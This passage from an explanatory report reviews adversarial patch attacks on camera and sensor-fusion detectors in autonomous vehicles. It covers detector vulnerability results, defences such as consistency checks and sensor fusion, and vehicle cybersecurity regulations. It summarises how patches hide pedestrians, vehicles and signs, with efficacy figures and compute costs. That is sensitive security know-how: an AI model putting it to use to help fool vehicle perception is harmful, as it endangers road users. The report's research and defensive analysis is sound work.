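| Detector | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road | Vehicle's score, no patch | Vehicle's score, patch on vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 88.6% | 55.3% | 0.71 | 0.22 |
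| UVTR | 85.0% | 86.2% | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 82.4% | 35.3% | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| DeepInteraction | 80.7% | 80.8% | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| TransFusion | 75.8% | 75.9% | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| PointAugmenting | 72.4% | 71.6% | 0.73 | 0.18 |

The most accurate detector lost 33 points of mAP to the road patch, while the least accurate lost less than one point. Scores on the full benchmark did not predict which detectors were vulnerable either. The two vulnerable detectors scored 66% and 68%, and three of the others scored between 65% and 70%.

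Cheng and colleagues traced the difference to the network that processes the camera images. Both vulnerable detectors used a Swin transformer, while most of the others used ResNet, a convolutional network that mainly processes small neighbourhoods instead of linking distant parts of the image. When they retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet, the areas where it was sensitive to attack shrank towards the objects.

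Accuracy is an incomplete measure even without an attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which moving one object around the background sometimes made a detector miss others. The paper also warns against neglecting accuracy, because a stop-sign model that resists tiny malicious changes but misses ordinary signs more often is not obviously an improvement.

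### Robustness to slight changes

Gilmer and colleagues found that more than fifty papers on defences used much the same test, which measures how often a model still gives the right answer when an attacker is allowed to make only small changes to an ordinary image. Many of these papers presented a better score as better security. Their most common real-world example was perhaps the altered street sign.

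A robustness score measured under a per-pixel limit does not cover patches. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 16/255 allows each pixel to change by about 0.06. A patch that turns a dark pixel of 0.1 into a bright one of 0.9 changes it by 0.8, about 13 times as much. Raising the limit to 0.8 would not help, because the attacker could then repaint almost the whole image. The scores have also been unreliable for attacks that stay within the limit. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

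As the previous section showed, training a detector on faint noise protected it from adversarial clothes designed for another model, but not from clothes designed against the detector itself.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, describe a defence meant to catch both faint changes and patches. Their software runs an object detector alongside a segmentation model, which outlines each object, and raises an alarm if the two disagree too much. If the models report N₁ and N₂ objects and M of these match in place and label, the consistency score simplifies to

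C = 2M / (N₁ + N₂)

The main tests used faint changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, each computed against one model. Most pairs of models separated attacked images from clean ones very well.

A faint change across the whole image can spoil many detections, whereas a hiding patch may remove only one. Suppose that both models normally find the same ten objects, which gives a score of 1. If a faint change leaves the detector with 12 boxes, only two of them correct, the score falls to 4/22, or 0.18. If a patch hides one pedestrian from the detector, the score falls only to 18/19, or 0.95. Chen and colleagues note that a cut-off of 0.75 would already flag some clean images, so a cut-off strict enough to catch the patch would cause many more false alarms.

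The paper also reports that the defence caught a physical patch aimed at traffic signs. This fits the formula, because the score drops to zero if the hidden sign is the only object in view. The defence may therefore work on an empty road but fail on a crowded street.

### Keeping the model secret

Cheng and colleagues suggest that carmakers could tighten security to keep their models from leaking. This would help against white-box attacks, but Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that an attacker can buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer its software, as others have done with Tesla's Autopilot. Some driving software is open source. Insiders can leak the rest, and a single leak would expose every car that runs the same model.

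An attacker may not need access to a vehicle's model. Cao and colleagues built adversarial objects against one driving system and found that they worked on others about 75% of the time. On production cars, patches built on public models to hide objects rarely worked, but false signs built on a public model were nearly always detected as real. Keeping a model secret therefore seems to hinder attacks that hide objects much more than attacks that make false ones appear.

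Query-based attacks have also become more efficient. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) needed 800 queries per object to fool two detectors they treated as black boxes. But they used the detectors' confidence scores, which cars seldom reveal.

### Adding lidar or radar

Cao and colleagues describe sensor fusion, which combines cameras with lidar or radar, as a widely recognised defence. Its supporters assume that an attacker cannot fool every sensor at once. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars and found that 16 proposed a defence based on fusion, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

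How much a camera attack matters depends on how the system combines its sensors. In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a set of rules merges the finished results. In feature-level fusion, a single network mixes numbers computed from the camera with numbers computed from the lidar. Cheng and colleagues explain the weakness of this second design with a simplified network, in which a mixed value c combines a camera value a and a lidar value b:

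c = w₁a + w₂b

Suppose a vehicle combines a camera score a and a lidar score b into c = w₁a + w₂b, where a high c indicates a pedestrian. An attack that changes a by Δ changes c by w₁Δ, even though the lidar data are untouched. For example, if the weights are 0.5 and 1, a is 0.8 and b is 0.9, then c is 1.3. If a patch pushes a down to −1, c falls to 0.4. The lidar still contributes 0.9, but the false camera score cancels more than half of it.

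A patch covering about a ninth of the vehicle's rear pushed the average score below the threshold on all six fusion detectors. Lidar helped a little, since the average score fell by 79% with fusion and by 90% on a camera-only detector.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the size of the patch in a driving simulator. The table shows the score that one fusion detector, DeepInteraction, gave to the target vehicle:

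| Distance | No patch | 1 × 1 m | 1 × 0.5 m | 0.5 × 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 8 m | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 10 m | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 15 m | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the smallest patch hides the vehicle at 8 metres but not at 10. A car at 50 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop even when braking hard, so it would normally have started braking before this patch took effect. The smaller patches are a threat mainly in slow traffic or when a car pulls away from a standstill, the situations Cheng and colleagues also emphasise.

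The evidence has other limits. The dataset tests used only two recorded drives, and the researchers designed the patch on the first half of each and tested it on the second. They compared the patches with no patch rather than with a plain one. In their physical test, they photographed three pedestrians near a printed road patch, which lowered the average score from 0.67 to 0.22. But they combined these photographs with lidar data from an older recording, so no lidar scanned the real scene.

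Li and colleagues provide the best evidence for fusion. They generated three-dimensional pedestrian figures and inserted them into recorded street scenes, 5 to 15 metres ahead of the car, with simulated lidar returns. A language model repeatedly edited the figure's description, for example by changing its clothes or adding a bag, and kept the edits that strengthened the attack.

| Figure designed to fool | Camera detector missed it | Fusion detector missed it | Both missed it |
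|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (control) | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Camera detector only | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| Fusion detector only | 15% | 87% | 14% |
| Both | 68% | 96% | 64% |

A figure designed to fool the camera detector was barely more likely than an ordinary one to escape the fusion detector. Figures designed for both detectors usually escaped both, and they fooled the fusion detector more often than figures designed for it alone, which suggests that the search does not reliably find the best design. Nobody built these figures or tested them with real sensors.

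The two studies are compatible. The patches that defeated fusion by changing only the camera images were optimised using gradients through the whole fusion system, while Li and colleagues' camera-only figures come from attacks that used no feedback from the fusion detector. Most of the patches in earlier sections also targeted cameras alone, so fusion might well stop many of them. It protects much less against an attacker who has a copy of the fusion model.

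Decision-level fusion may be harder to defeat with a flat patch. Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, use this approach. Cheng and colleagues did not attack them, but expected an attack's success to depend on how heavily the rules weighted each sensor. Cao and colleagues defeated both systems by changing an object's shape, because a sticker barely affects what lidar measures. They designed a traffic cone that looked slightly worn or broken. In simulation, a car running Apollo hit this cone in all 100 runs but never hit a normal cone.

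An attack can also combine shape and pattern. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) placed an object with an adversarial shape and texture on a car's roof in recorded scenes, and detectors missed the car more than half the time. The camera images contributed more to the attack's success than the lidar data.

Radar has been studied less. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that blurring or distorting the camera images badly degraded five systems that combine cameras with radar. Disturbing the radar data did much less harm. These attacks did not use patches, but the results suggest such systems depend heavily on the camera.

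Designers also have to decide what the car should do when its camera and lidar disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, hiding a pedestrian from the camera achieves nothing, but a false obstacle in either sensor stops the car. If it brakes only when both agree, false obstacles become harder to create and real ones easier to hide. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a paper on fooling lidar with mirrors, describes how a real obstacle could be missed without an attack. In poor light, a camera may miss an obstacle that lidar detects, and a simple cross-check would then discard the obstacle as false.

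Sensor fusion helps least with traffic signs because, as Chen and colleagues point out, only the camera can read them. Lidar can measure a roadside sign but can't distinguish a limit of 40 from one of 60. A stored map can supply the limit if it is up to date. Cars that rely on cameras alone, such as Tesla's, also have no second sensor to correct the camera's errors on pedestrians or vehicles.

### Why not just knock the sign over?

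Gilmer and colleagues object that an attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle. Even without an attacker, wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A car must therefore drive safely when its detector is wrong about a sign, and a patch achieves little against a car that can.

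The tests on production cars strengthen this argument, since a bag over a sign hides it from every car and the patches hid signs from very few. But Gilmer and colleagues were mainly criticising research on faint changes. They concluded that researchers should study the attacks a real adversary would choose, not that they should ignore attacks on cars. Patches have some advantages for such an adversary.

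Anyone can notice and report a missing stop sign, but people may still recognise a patched one and assume that it works, so the patch may go unnoticed for longer. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack can go undetected for longer and is easier to deny. This advantage is limited, though, because the less conspicuous stop-sign patterns tended to be the least effective.

Patches are also cheap to copy. Cheng and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics card to map a detector's weak areas and three more to compute a patch, after which each copy costs only the printing. Bags are cheap too, so this matters mainly if the attacker wants to do something a bag cannot, such as affect one model of car and leave other traffic alone.

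Shen and colleagues describe attacks that make a car see a nonexistent stationary obstacle or a permanent red light, which removing a sign could not do. The car could get stuck and block the road behind it. An attacker could put up a real stop sign instead, but human drivers would stop too, and someone would soon question why it was there.

Gilmer and colleagues' argument is weakest when the target is a person or a vehicle. An attacker cannot discreetly cover a pedestrian, and maps do not show where pedestrians are. A car also cannot give way to someone it has not detected, whereas it can still approach a junction cautiously if a sign is missing. In a simulator, Cheng and colleagues' road patch cut a fusion detector's average precision for pedestrians from 45.7% to 18.4%, even though the patch was designed using images of different pedestrians.

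### What vehicle rules and standards ask

UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) is the main international rule on attacks against vehicles. The text published in the Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), is in force and includes amendments up to Supplement 3. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne, manufacturers must run a certified system for managing cyber risks and show that each type of vehicle is protected before it can go on sale. The rule has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

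An annex to R155 lists 69 attack vectors or risks. VicOne's *What is UN R155?* gives examples involving servers, communication channels, software updates and human error. A patch does not fit well among these because the attacker does not break into anything. The attacker changes only the scene, while the camera and software work as designed.

The other texts divide the problem between them:

| Text | What it covers | How it bears on patches |
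|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping | Sets driving tests, and relies on R155 for cyber attacks |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering | A manufacturer can include patches in its threat analysis |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from the limits of a system that has no fault | Covers worn or unusual signs, but leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | Gives guidance on errors in AI models |
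| EU AI Act | AI systems, according to their risk | Reaches type-approved vehicles only indirectly |

Neither these texts nor R155 appears to specify a test or a maximum success rate for adversarial patches. The ISO documents are voluntary, although many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434 to comply with R155.

The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing these attacks, because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. But Article 2 exempts AI systems covered by EU vehicle-approval law from most of the Act, including Article 15. Instead, the European Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes future rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

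Newer rules require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation includes this requirement but is not yet in force, because countries have six months to object. A parallel global regulation also requires simulated, track and road tests, and monitoring after launch, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

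The draft global regulation on autonomous vehicles favoured a safety case over a single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore include patches in its safety case, but would have to choose which ones to test. To be informative, the evidence would need to include the size of the patches, their distance from the car, and whether the attacker knew the model. Manufacturers usually submit such evidence to approval authorities without publishing it in full, so outsiders can't easily tell who has tested for patches or how.
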